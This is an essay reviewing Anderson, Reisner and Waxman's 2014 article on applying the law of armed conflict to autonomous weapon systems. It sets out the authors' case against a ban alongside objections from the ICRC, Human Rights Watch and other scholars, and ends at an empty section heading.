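# Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) on Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapons

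## The article, its authors and the law it starts from

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can choose targets and attack them without any further human decision. A few existing weapons come close, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2012 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over what law should apply as such weapons move into places where civilians live. Some want a treaty that bans them. Others think the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how parties may fight a war, already covers them and needs only some adapting. (Lawyers also call these rules international humanitarian law.)

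In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman and the former Israeli military lawyer Daniel Reisner argue that the law should be adapted to these weapons. The 26-page article appeared in volume 90 of *International Law Studies*, a journal of the US Naval War College. In *Readings* (2014), a notice on the national-security law site Lawfare, Anderson and Waxman traced the article to an expert forum held at the college in Newport, Rhode Island, in February 2014.

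Anderson, Reisner and Waxman open with three questions. Do autonomous weapons differ from other new weapons, and if so, how? Can and should states regulate them within the existing law of armed conflict? If so, how should they do it, and if not, what should they use instead?

They answer the first question with a qualified yes. Autonomous weapons have special features that create risks and make the law harder to apply. Perhaps the most important is that people may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do, follow its reasoning at the time, or even reconstruct it afterwards. But the authors deny that this makes the weapons "game changers", because soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand. This matters because rules written for guided missiles can probably be extended to a machine that picks its own targets if the two differ only in degree, but perhaps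 not if they differ in kind.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman answer the second question by arguing that existing law can regulate autonomous weapons and that an outright ban would be "misguided". They answer the third by proposing a "three-tiered process", in which rules develop among states, within each state, and among arms makers and militaries.

### What counts as autonomous

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman take their definition from a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In military usage, "engage" means attack. "Select" is harder to define, since a loose reading would cover a landmine that goes off when someone steps on it. The authors take it to mean choosing among possible targets, so they leave out simple mines.

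They also treat autonomy as the far end of a scale. In their example, a robot first recognises an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. A later model shoots unless the soldier vetoes the attack. A third fires on its own and needs permission only when expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. At the end of the scale the human role is "vanishingly small". They do not argue over exactly where autonomy begins. They cite the American Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons that are already autonomous or nearly so. These systems fire at other machines while human operators watch and can override them. No weapon in 2014 could determine on its own whether a person was a civilian.

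In an earlier essay, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), Anderson and Waxman defined autonomy by how adaptable the machine is. They called a robot automated if it carried out pre-programmed actions in a controlled setting, and autonomous if it could generate new actions in response to unpredictable surroundings. The Pentagon's definition depends instead on who picks the target, so a fairly simple missile-defence gun can count as autonomous, while a very clever robot that waits for a soldier's order does not.

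### The debate they joined

The 2012 directive set limits and procedures for developing and deploying autonomous weapons, and in 2014 Anderson, Reisner and Waxman still called it the most extensive public statement by any state on the subject. In the month the directive was issued, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called on states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Human Rights Watch also claimed that such weapons appeared unable to comply even with existing law. Anderson and Waxman considered this claim more controversial than the proposed ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford.

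In May 2014, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers, held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. A major theme was "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep a real role in decisions to use force. The article appeared a few months later, when most governments had not yet published a policy on such weapons.

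### Who the authors were

Anderson taught at American University's Washington College of Law and wrote on the laws of war and on weapons technology. Waxman was a professor at Columbia Law School and had held senior policy posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.

Reisner spent 19 years as a government lawyer and headed the Israeli military's International Law Department from 1995 to 2004, according to his firm's profile, Herzog's *Daniel Reisner*. He also helped negotiate with Jordan and the Palestinians. Elyakim Rubinstein led Israel's delegation to the Jordan talks and later became attorney general. In *On the Passing of a Star*, Rubinstein (2026) recalled that the army had assigned Reisner, then a young major, to the military side of those talks, and that he was soon working on water and borders.

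According to Bob's *Meet the godfather of Israeli experts on international law and war crimes*, Reisner was in charge of the department when it stopped treating Palestinian violence as a matter of law enforcement and began treating it as armed conflict. The change matters because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters in circumstances where police would have to try to arrest them. Reisner later opened a law practice that merged into the Tel Aviv firm Herzog in 2008, and by 2014 he was its partner for international law, defence, homeland security and aerospace. He died in 2026. The American Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists' *In Memory of Adv. Daniel Reisner* is dated 15 July 2026.

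In a footnote the authors disclose that they "include former national security government officials" of both the United States and Israel. Both states are among those with the most to lose from a ban, and the article's own examples of near-autonomous weapons are American and Israeli. That background gave the authors a working knowledge of how military lawyers review weapons and plan attacks, and may also have inclined them to trust those lawyers. The article mentions Reisner's commercial work only in the line that gives his job. A later trade-directory entry, WorldECR's *Daniel Reisner*, lists Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Google and Microsoft among his clients, but does not indicate that he advised any of them on autonomous weapons.

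### Four rules

The authors start from two branches of law. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, and targeting law determines whether a particular attack with a lawful weapon is lawful. Most of the argument relies on four rules, all of which appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Rule | What it requires | Example | Articles of the Protocol |
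|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only what is military. | A pilot may bomb a tank but not the bus behind it. | 48 |
| Proportionality | Attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. | A commander may not flatten a full apartment block to kill one sniper. | 51 and 57 |
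| Precautions in attack | Those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians. | A planner times a strike on a depot for the night, when its civilian workers are at home. | 57 and 58 |
| Weapons review | A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must check whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. | Pentagon lawyers turned down blinding lasers in the 1990s. | 36 |

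The first three govern attacks and depend on judgements made in advance. Proportionality compares expected harm with expected advantage, so an attack that kills more civilians than anyone foresaw is not unlawful for that reason alone. Lawyers assess the commander's decision on the information available at the time. The word "feasible" also leaves room for discretion, and there is no formula for "excessive". Anderson and colleagues describe the comparison between civilian lives and military gain as "apples and oranges", and note that some military lawyers reason from one past case to the next. The article's main legal question is whether a machine could make such judgements.

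States are responsible for reviewing weapons long before any battle. Reviewers first check whether a weapon is unlawful per se, meaning illegal by its nature however it is used. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman give three grounds for this. The first is that nobody can direct the weapon at a military target in its intended uses. The second is that its nature is to cause combatants unnecessary suffering, as with shells full of glass shards that X-rays cannot find in a wound. The third is that nobody can control its harmful effects, and the standard example is a virus that can spread anywhere. Very few weapons are unlawful on any of these grounds, because soldiers can also properly use almost any weapon they can misuse.

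### Treaty law and customary law

A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law binds states generally. A customary rule forms when states follow a practice widely and consistently in the belief that the law requires it. Both the practice and the belief are necessary. If a government reviews its weapons only because it finds this prudent, it is following a policy it can drop, and its reviews do not help establish a customary rule.

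Neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I, so the rules in the table bind them only to the extent that they are also customary law. This matters little for distinction and proportionality, which the authors treat as part of the customary core. The duty to take precautions is less settled. The authors write that American and Israeli forces take strict precautions, but that neither state has formally published a position on whether customary law requires them to.

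The position on weapons review is similar. According to Anderson and colleagues, scholars widely regard Article 36 as customary law for new "means" of warfare (weapons) but disagree about new "methods" (tactics and procedures). They add that neither the United States nor Israel appears to have given an official view on the customary status of each part of the article, although both have long run formal reviews much like those it requires. This weakens their argument, because they rely on review for much of what campaigners want a ban to achieve, yet for two leading developers of these weapons the duty to review rests more on practice and scholarly opinion than on anything either government has formally accepted. The distinction between means and methods could also cause difficulty. If an army keeps an old gun but stops letting its operator veto shots, lawyers could argue over whether it has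 a new weapon or a new procedure.

In January 2009, Reisner told the newspaper *Haaretz* that "an act that is forbidden today becomes permissible if executed by enough countries". A critic of Israeli policy later quoted the remark in MERIP's *Israel as innovator in the mainstreaming of extreme violence* (2016). Reisner was talking about targeted killing, and the 2014 article contains nothing so blunt. Still, anyone who proposes to let rules develop from state practice has to consider that practice may loosen the law as well as refine it.

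### What changed from the earlier essays

According to its first footnote, the article expands the 2013 Hoover essay, which grew out of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*. The draft of that first piece is dated 5 April 2012, about seven months before the Pentagon directive and *Losing Humanity*. So Anderson and Waxman had settled on their main position before the campaign for a ban took its best-known form. All three texts hold that autonomy will arrive in small steps, that a ban would be hard to define and enforce, and that it might deprive civilians of the benefit of more precise weapons.

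The biggest change from the earlier work is the intended reader. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman advised the United States to resist the habit of secrecy, explain how it reviews weapons, and agree on standards with allies before others set them. The 2014 article addresses states in general.

The article's legal analysis is also fuller. The Hoover essay has two tests for whether a weapon is unlawful per se and mentions precautions only in a parenthesis. The article adds the test of uncontrollable effects and spends about two pages on precautions, which the authors suspect may be the hardest targeting rule for a machine to satisfy where civilians are present. But it gives much less room to four objections that the Hoover essay works through in turn: that machines will never be good enough, that only a moral agent should decide to kill, that nobody would answer for a machine's crimes, and that safer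 wars will be more frequent. The article touches on all four, but the Hoover essay has the more developed reply on accountability.

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called the choice between human and machine "morally incidental", provided the weapon performed to the legal standard. After the CCW meeting, they and Reisner applied that idea to a new target, meaningful human control, arguing that rules should stay neutral between people and machines and aim only at reducing the harm of war. Anderson and Waxman chose this passage to quote on Lawfare.

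The claims about customary law grew more cautious with each version. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman thought it almost certain that the United States regarded Article 36 as binding custom. A year later they wrote that the United States "very likely accepts" the Protocol's provisions on weapons and targeting as custom. In 2014, writing with Reisner, a former Israeli official, they said only that neither the US nor the Israeli government seemed to have taken an official position, and explained that their past government posts made it prudent to point this out.

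The article is also more open to treaties than the earlier Hoover essay, which recommends national norms and best practices as "a better approach than treaties". Anderson and colleagues still want informal discussion to come first, but they accept that some international instrument "is probably needed eventually". At a minimum, it would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that these weapons are not inherently illegal, and that customary law requires states to review them. If the United States and Israel endorsed such a text, they would accept the duty to review, which a footnote in the article leaves in doubt.

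## Whether existing rules can govern a weapon that chooses its targets

Anderson and colleagues deny that autonomy makes a weapon unlawful per se. They argue that an autonomous weapon can satisfy the rules on targeting in some places and not in others, so its lawfulness depends on where and how commanders use it. Both arguments draw on Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, and Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer who taught there. Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) replied to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* three months after it came out. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) then expanded the reply into a full legal analysis.

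### Three ways for a weapon to be unlawful in itself

Lawyers call a weapon indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a military target. Schmitt's example of an inaccurate weapon that does not fit this definition is the Scud, a missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq broke the law by firing Scuds at cities, where they could not reliably hit military targets. The missile itself remained lawful because Iraq could also use it against troops in open desert or against very large bases. By the same reasoning, Schmitt holds that a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be a lawful weapon if there are places without civilians in which to use it, such as a remote desert where it could attack tanks.

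A weapon's legality still depends partly on its intended use. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a robot built to hunt fighters in cities would be unlawful per se if it could not tell fighters from residents. A cruder machine meant for empty places would need a limit that kept it there, such as a short range or a programmed boundary. Arguably it would also need a time limit, since few places stay free of civilians for long.

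The ban on unnecessary suffering concerns what a weapon does to a combatant's body. A bullet makes the same wound whoever or whatever decided to fire it, so autonomy does not affect whether a weapon violates the ban. An autonomous vehicle that fired shells full of undetectable glass would violate it only because of the shells.

The standard example of a weapon with uncontrollable effects is a virus. Schmitt and Thurnher add an autonomous program that attacks computer networks shared by an army and civilians. This weapon would also be unlawful because of what it releases, if its malware were likely to spread through the civilian part of the networks and do physical damage there.

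Anderson and colleagues conclude that none of the three tests makes a weapon illegal "solely on account of it being autonomous", provided that the machine has "sufficiently reliable parameters" and can strike specific targets on the same legal terms as a human soldier. This refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon must be unlawful, but leaves open whether any particular machine meets the condition.

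### Unpredictable weapons and uncontrolled effects

This conclusion is hardest to defend for machines that learn. In a footnote, Anderson and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a weapon is "uncontrollable" because its programming works with probabilities and nobody can predict every decision it makes. They answer that the rule concerns uncontrolled effects, not uncontrolled weapons. A virus keeps infecting people wherever it spreads, whereas a drone's missile explodes once, with a known blast radius, even if nobody foresaw which truck the drone would pick.

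This is a persuasive reading of the third test. But unpredictability also bears on the first test, because a user who cannot tell what a machine will attack has hardly directed it at a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, takes up this point in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is comparable to "blind firing". It is most concerned about systems that change their behaviour after an attack has begun and swarms that behave in ways nobody designed. Engineers can describe the behaviour of these systems only in probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects on that basis. It concludes that such machine-learning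 weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

The ICRC's objection is stronger against systems that keep learning in the field than against those frozen after training. With a frozen system, engineers can test the exact version that an army will use. They may be unable to explain a particular decision, but they can measure how often the system errs in given conditions. If the system keeps learning in the field, the army is using a version that the engineers haven't tested, and the objection is hard to answer.

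If the objection ruled out frozen systems, it would also rule out artillery, because gunners rely on probabilities too. A shell lands somewhere in a zone around the point of aim, and nobody considers artillery unlawful per se for that reason. But a person chooses that point, and gunners know roughly how widely shells scatter around it, whereas a recognition system's mistakes depend on what is in front of its sensors. Its test results hold only while the battlefield resembles the test, and the error rate could change overnight if families fled in the same model of truck as the enemy uses.

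Anderson and colleagues also disagree with the ICRC about what a user must know. They think a general grasp of the weapon's operating parameters, capabilities and limits is enough, while the ICRC also wants the weapon's effects to be explainable. A reliable weapon whose effects cannot be explained would meet only the first standard. The text of Additional Protocol I favours this narrower requirement, since it forbids means of combat that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit, and does not mention explanation.

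Schmitt and Thurnher and the ICRC also disagree over how much of a weapon's intended use has to be lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher consider a weapon indiscriminate only if soldiers could not use it discriminately in any of the circumstances it is intended for. The ICRC requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. A patrol robot meant for both deserts and villages, but reliable only in deserts, would meet Schmitt and Thurnher's standard but not the ICRC's.

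### Distinction depends on the setting

Distinction calls for reasonable judgement in the circumstances, and Anderson and colleagues stress how much the circumstances vary. They imagine fighter aircraft that fly too fast for any pilot, and so need automatic weapons too, over open ocean where there are no civilians to confuse with the enemy. They expect distinction to be very difficult for a fully autonomous system in a city where combatants and civilians mix. The same machine could therefore be lawful over the ocean but not in the city.

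A hypothetical example, not taken from the article, shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a system attacks 99% of the military objects it meets and wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian ones. The table gives the average result in two settings with 1,000 objects each.

| Setting | Military objects present | Civilian objects present | Military objects attacked | Civilian objects attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilian objects |
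|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 50 | 950 | 49.5 | 9.5 | about 16% |
| Sea | 950 | 50 | 940.5 | 0.5 | about 0.05% |

The machine is equally accurate in both rows. It does far worse in the city because there are far more civilian objects that it could mistake for targets. To bring the city figure down to 1%, it would have to attack only one in every 1,900 civilian objects it encountered. In practice the gap would probably be wider, since targets are harder to identify on a crowded street than on open water.

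The law sets no numerical threshold that would make 0.05% acceptable and 16% unacceptable. A lawyer would consider whether a reasonable commander who knew these figures would have used the machine there. This flexibility lets old rules cover new weapons, but it also means that two competent lawyers could disagree about the same test results.

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection is still that computers lack the human-level judgement needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The ICRC makes this objection more precise by distinguishing objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only while someone uses them that way. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards. Autonomous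 weapons match sensor readings against a general target profile, which works well for a submarine but poorly for a truck whose status depends on its current use.

People are harder still to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it to fire. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

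Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law already has a rule for uncertainty. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Engineers could in theory program a machine to measure that doubt. A small body would suggest a child and raise the doubt, while a missile launch would lower it. The machine would hold its fire whenever the doubt exceeded a preset level. It could also wait for the enemy to shoot first, since it has no life to protect.

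They add that people have a poor record. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American pilots over Iraq looked at two US Army helicopters from close range, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases give good reason not to treat a human operator as a guarantee against mistakes, but they do little to show that a machine could recognise surrender. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves wrote in 2013 that software for reading gestures and intentions was in its infancy.

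### Proportionality has no formula

Anderson and colleagues think proportionality will rarely be a problem for autonomous weapons in an uninhabited desert or an undersea battle, where there is no civilian harm to weigh. They call it an open question whether anyone could build a system that applied the rule in a city. Better sensors would not resolve this, since the rule has no formula for engineers to program. They add that many military lawyers doubt whether human soldiers can truly apply the rule either.

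Schmitt and Thurnher consider civilian harm and military advantage separately. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a standard method that accounts for the weapon's precision, its blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside them. A machine could use this method. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on how the war is going. An attack on a command post that is expected to kill five civilians offers more advantage early in the fighting than when the enemy is close to defeat.

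They propose that a person set the limit on acceptable civilian harm beforehand. They suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the fighting became less intense, the commander could lower the limit or choose not to deploy the weapon. Later systems might adjust the limit themselves, for example by raising it when they detected a concentration of tanks or a tank heading to the front.

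A fixed limit on civilian deaths per target takes no account of changes in the target's military value after the limit is set. Under a limit of one per tank, a machine that met twenty tanks in a day could kill twenty civilians, even if destroying the last few tanks no longer brought any advantage. The ICRC holds that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, and may weigh the advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to a single attack, such as an assault on the linked radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike needs its own justification.

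Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, from both people and machines. They also expect that, for the immediate future, people will still make the real proportionality decision when they program a system or send it into a particular area.

### Precautions fall mostly on commanders

Anderson and colleagues place most of the duty to take precautions on commanders, who choose the weapons and write the rules of engagement before an attack begins. The soldier who fires often knows little about the wider operation, even with the target in view, and cannot revise the plan. A machine that carried out one part of a larger attack would be in a similar position.

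Even so, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman think this may be the hardest rule for a machine to follow among civilians. Like a human commander, a fully autonomous system would probably have to be able to break off or change an attack when that was feasible. Its planners would have to foresee the conditions it might meet, and a machine operating entirely on its own would have to handle any they had missed. They are reassured that a weapon so detached from human planning is "a long way away, if not entirely fanciful".

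Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also predicted that small technical advances would bring these systems into places with more civilians. By 2025, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* pointed to broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The ICRC, however, still found that armies used most autonomous weapons only where civilians were absent or kept out, and that operators supervised almost all of them in real time.

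The ICRC says that because the weapon determines the time, place and target of each strike, the user must be satisfied when activating it that every possible strike will be lawful. The user must account for anything that might trigger the weapon anywhere in its area of operation while it is active, including reasonably foreseeable changes in the situation. The ICRC thinks users can do this only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes. It adds that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because attackers must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful.

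Schmitt and Thurnher come closer to this than their opposition to a ban might suggest. They write that the longer a machine operates after a person last programmed it, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate and the less reasonable its use. For instance, people in an area may have changed their habits since planners studied their movements. They also hold that an attacker must choose a human-controlled weapon over an autonomous one if doing so would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or seriously endangering the operator. The ICRC reads the rule in much the same way, but its general limits would bind a commander in advance, while Schmitt and Thurnher leave more to judgement in each operation.

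### A duty to exercise discretion

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two Israeli law professors, raise an objection that better technology would not remove. In *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), they observe that most wars are now between a state and an armed group, without clear limits in space or time. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), the chapter that grew out of that paper, they describe modern war as states exercising executive power against individuals, and infer that basic principles of administrative law, the law that governs officials, should apply to it.

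Administrative law commonly requires officials with discretion to consider each case individually. A licensing officer who refused all applications by a fixed rule, without reading them, would act unlawfully even if most of the refusals were right. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that attackers must likewise exercise discretion case by case, that autonomous weapons cannot do this, and that these weapons are therefore unlawful.

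*Programmed to Obey* (2025) raises a related objection based on the law of armed conflict itself. That law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, so a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill. On this argument, a machine could follow the rules better than people do and still be unable to show more restraint than the rules require.

Schmitt and Thurnher had answered an earlier version of the discretion argument in 2013. They agreed that machines would be unlikely to make such subjective judgements for the foreseeable future, but held that people would still make them earlier, when engineers and operators set the machine's thresholds and when a commander orders it into battle. The machine would then apply those thresholds much as a soldier follows rules of engagement. Anderson and colleagues similarly separate the human decision to deploy a system,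 including its settings, from the decisions the system makes afterwards. They argue that good human choices at deployment should reduce the system's later errors.

This answers the claim that nobody exercises judgement, but not the claim that someone must judge each case before an attack, because a commander who sets a threshold in advance has not considered the particular person the machine later finds. It is doubtful that the law of armed conflict contains such a demanding duty. Gunners lawfully shell enemy positions without seeing who is in them, and soldiers usually carry out orders without reassessing the case, although they must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful. The ICRC also insists on human judgement specific to the context, but accepts that people can exercise it when they activate the weapon.

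Lieblich and Benvenisti therefore need to borrow the duty from administrative law. Their case is stronger when a state hunts suspected fighters in territory it dominates than when a ship shoots down missiles, where there is no individual for the state to consider.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Human Rights Watch claimed in *Losing Humanity* that there was "no fair and effective way" to assign legal responsibility for a fully autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. Schmitt rejects the premise that no human is responsible when no human controls the particular strike. Anyone who programmed a machine to commit war crimes would be responsible for them, as would a superior who knew or should have known about it and did nothing. He thinks it much more likely that an operator would send a machine that cannot tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two mix. That operator would be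 guilty of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as would a commander who ordered it. In their joint article, Schmitt and Thurnher add that the system's designers would be liable only if they had designed it to commit a crime.

Anderson and colleagues hold that the commander is responsible for an operation, including the choice of weapons. The legal test is whether the commander acted reasonably and in good faith.

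These replies work well for people who were malicious or careless, but less well if a commander sends a thoroughly tested machine into a suitable area and it destroys an ambulance for reasons nobody could have foreseen. A criminal court would probably convict no one. The law already accepts similar outcomes when people make honest mistakes. But investigators can ask a human crew what they saw and why they fired. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman concede that with a learning machine, it may be impossible even to reconstruct what happened.

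The ICRC's 2025 paper does not cover accountability, but its position on foresight bears directly on it. If the law forbids commanders to activate a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate, a commander who does so is at fault from the moment of activation, and claiming that nobody could have predicted the outcome amounts to admitting that fault. If commanders need only a general grasp of the weapon's capabilities and limits, as Anderson and colleagues hold, the same claim may be a defence.

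## The case against a ban or a moratorium

States can forbid a weapon even if it has lawful uses. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman argued against three proposals about autonomous weapons. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch proposed a pre-emptive ban on weapons that can choose to use lethal force "without human input or supervision". It also proposed that states review technologies that might lead to such weapons.

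In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed that each state stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots until states agreed on an international framework. The British group Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on weapons review, wanted to require "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill. This would set a minimum level of human involvement rather than a maximum level of machine autonomy.

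Some supporters of these proposals thought that machines would never be good enough, or that only a moral agent should decide to kill. Others accepted that the weapons might turn out to be lawful but thought the unknown risks justified forbidding them anyway.

### Drawing a line on a scale

Anderson and colleagues object that a ban has no obvious starting point on their scale of automation, which runs from a robot that only alerts its operator to one that acts without the operator's permission.

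Human Rights Watch's ban would clearly allow a robot that only gives alerts and forbid one that attacks without asking a human. The cases in between are harder, because an operator with a veto may really supervise one gun but not forty. To address this, Human Rights Watch treated a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was too limited to matter, but someone would still have to judge how much supervision is enough. Anderson and colleagues add that even "lethal" is unclear, since a machine that attacks a tank is aiming at an object with people inside.

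Anderson and Waxman repeated this argument in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), but emphasized the operator more. They wrote that autonomy depends on the abilities of both the machine and its operator, so lawyers must assess each system separately.

A continuum makes any line somewhat arbitrary, but lawmakers often draw such lines, including in weapons treaties. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions draws one at ten explosive submunitions, though there is no special difference between nine and ten. As the ICRC notes, the treaty exempts some weapons with fewer than ten, provided that each submunition can detect and engage a single target and disable itself.

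The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent, because states agreed to it before any army had fielded the weapon. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and lets armies use lasers against equipment. Anderson and colleagues cite it in a footnote to show that a weapon's lawfulness depends on its intended use. But it also weakens their argument that it is hard to draw a line between permitted and banned systems, since states banned one use of a technology while allowing others.

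Landmines are another precedent, and the ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted them in 1980 and added stricter rules in 1996 on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay active. In 1997 most states banned mines designed to be set off by a person, but not those meant for vehicles. The precedents show that an imperfect legal line can work for a particular device. It is harder to draw one around autonomy, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

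### Enforcing the line

Anderson and colleagues think outsiders would struggle to tell whether a state was obeying a ban. A supervised weapon and an autonomous one have much the same design, and an army that can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. Whether the override gives a human real control also depends on staffing, training and the pace of battle, and an inspector would learn little about these by examining the weapon in a depot.

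The mine ban does not answer this objection. An expert can see from a mine's fuse what sets it off, whereas a missile crater looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. Records of each attack might help. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) demands that military AI systems be traceable. But outsiders could use such records only if a government shared them.

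However, much of the existing law of armed conflict is also hard to verify. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a commander weighed civilian harm before an attack, yet Anderson and colleagues do not conclude that the proportionality rule is useless. Their own proposal relies on weapons reviews that states often keep secret. A ban could still influence what law-abiding governments buy and what companies agree to build, even if it did little to stop a government willing to cheat.

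### States outside a ban

Anderson and colleagues worry that a ban would give a technological advantage to states that refused to join or secretly broke it. The advantage could be large, since they think the faster system wins a fight if other things are equal. Private companies would also keep improving the underlying technology for cars and surgery. The authors reject a moratorium partly because they think the law of armed conflict already provides a legal framework, so development need not stop while states look for a new one.

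Experience with mines partly supports both sides. The ICRC says anti-personnel mines are still around partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before potential adversaries do. It also reports that the number of mine victims has fallen enormously since the 1997 treaty. So a ban can protect many civilians even if some powerful states stay out.

How much a state would lose by joining a ban depends on what the ban covers. Speed matters most in stopping missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to react. It probably matters less in a search for individual fighters, so Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's argument is stronger against a total ban than against a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

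### Gains in accuracy and restraint

Anderson and colleagues also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Machines do not panic or seek revenge, and an army that is not risking its own soldiers has less reason to use heavy force to protect them. Human Rights Watch had objected that machines lack compassion, but Anderson and colleagues reply that much of the law of armed conflict exists to control the effects of soldiers' fear and anger.

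Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also expect speed to help protect civilians, who have less time to move into danger when an attack comes soon after a target is identified. Their example is Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and could not stay overhead long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city, so NATO asked the United States for drones.

But people flew those drones by remote control, so the example supports using aircraft that can stay over a target for longer, not machines that choose targets. Anderson and colleagues cite no trial in which an autonomous weapon harmed fewer civilians than soldiers did, and they say only that such weapons "may" or "could" reduce harm.

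When Anderson and Waxman wrote about reduced harm in 2017, they still added the proviso "assuming there are any such gains". They also cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks researchers should treat a machine's ability to follow the law as a hypothesis and test it by trying to build such a machine. Heyns's proposed moratorium on testing would have made that difficult.

Some later evidence is discouraging. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data on Maven, a military system that uses AI to help find and select targets. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The figures also measure how well Maven recognized objects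 in images, not how well an autonomous weapon performs. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

A ban on full autonomy would still allow some of the possible gains. An army could use better sensors, or a machine that blocks a shot when it detects a child, while a person still approved each attack. The ban would give up only the extra benefit of removing that person. This benefit is easy to see in missile defence, but nobody has shown it in a crowded city.

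### Neutrality and human dignity

If machines did prove better, Anderson and colleagues would want armies to use them, since they think rules should be "scrupulously neutral" between people and machines. They read the legal principle of humanity as favouring whichever lawful means best protects people, not as requiring a person to operate the weapon.

Some critics object that killing by machine violates the victim's dignity even when the machine hits the right target. Anderson and Waxman discuss the ethicist Wendell Wallach's related argument that only a being with a conscience and moral judgement should decide to kill. They reply that dignity must eventually give way if a machine clearly kills fewer people and does less damage. They also expect that people who come to trust self-driving cars may want similar technology in weapons.

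This reply is hard to reconcile with strict neutrality. If dignity has to give way to better results, it must have some weight, so a machine that performed only as well as a soldier would be the worse choice. The comparison with cars also gives the reply little support, because a car kills a pedestrian through a malfunction or error, whereas a weapon's users want it to kill its target. Anderson and Waxman could still argue that saving enough lives outweighs the loss of dignity, but they would first need evidence that the machines save lives.

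They also argue that the main principles of the law of armed conflict regulate conduct according to its effects, while a requirement of human control prescribes a particular way of fighting. The ban on blinding lasers does not fit this account well. A soldier may shoot an enemy dead but may not use a laser designed to blind him, although many people would rather lose their sight than their life. Permanent blindness is an effect, but states were not simply minimising total harm when they banned these lasers.

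### Human control and the Minab school strike

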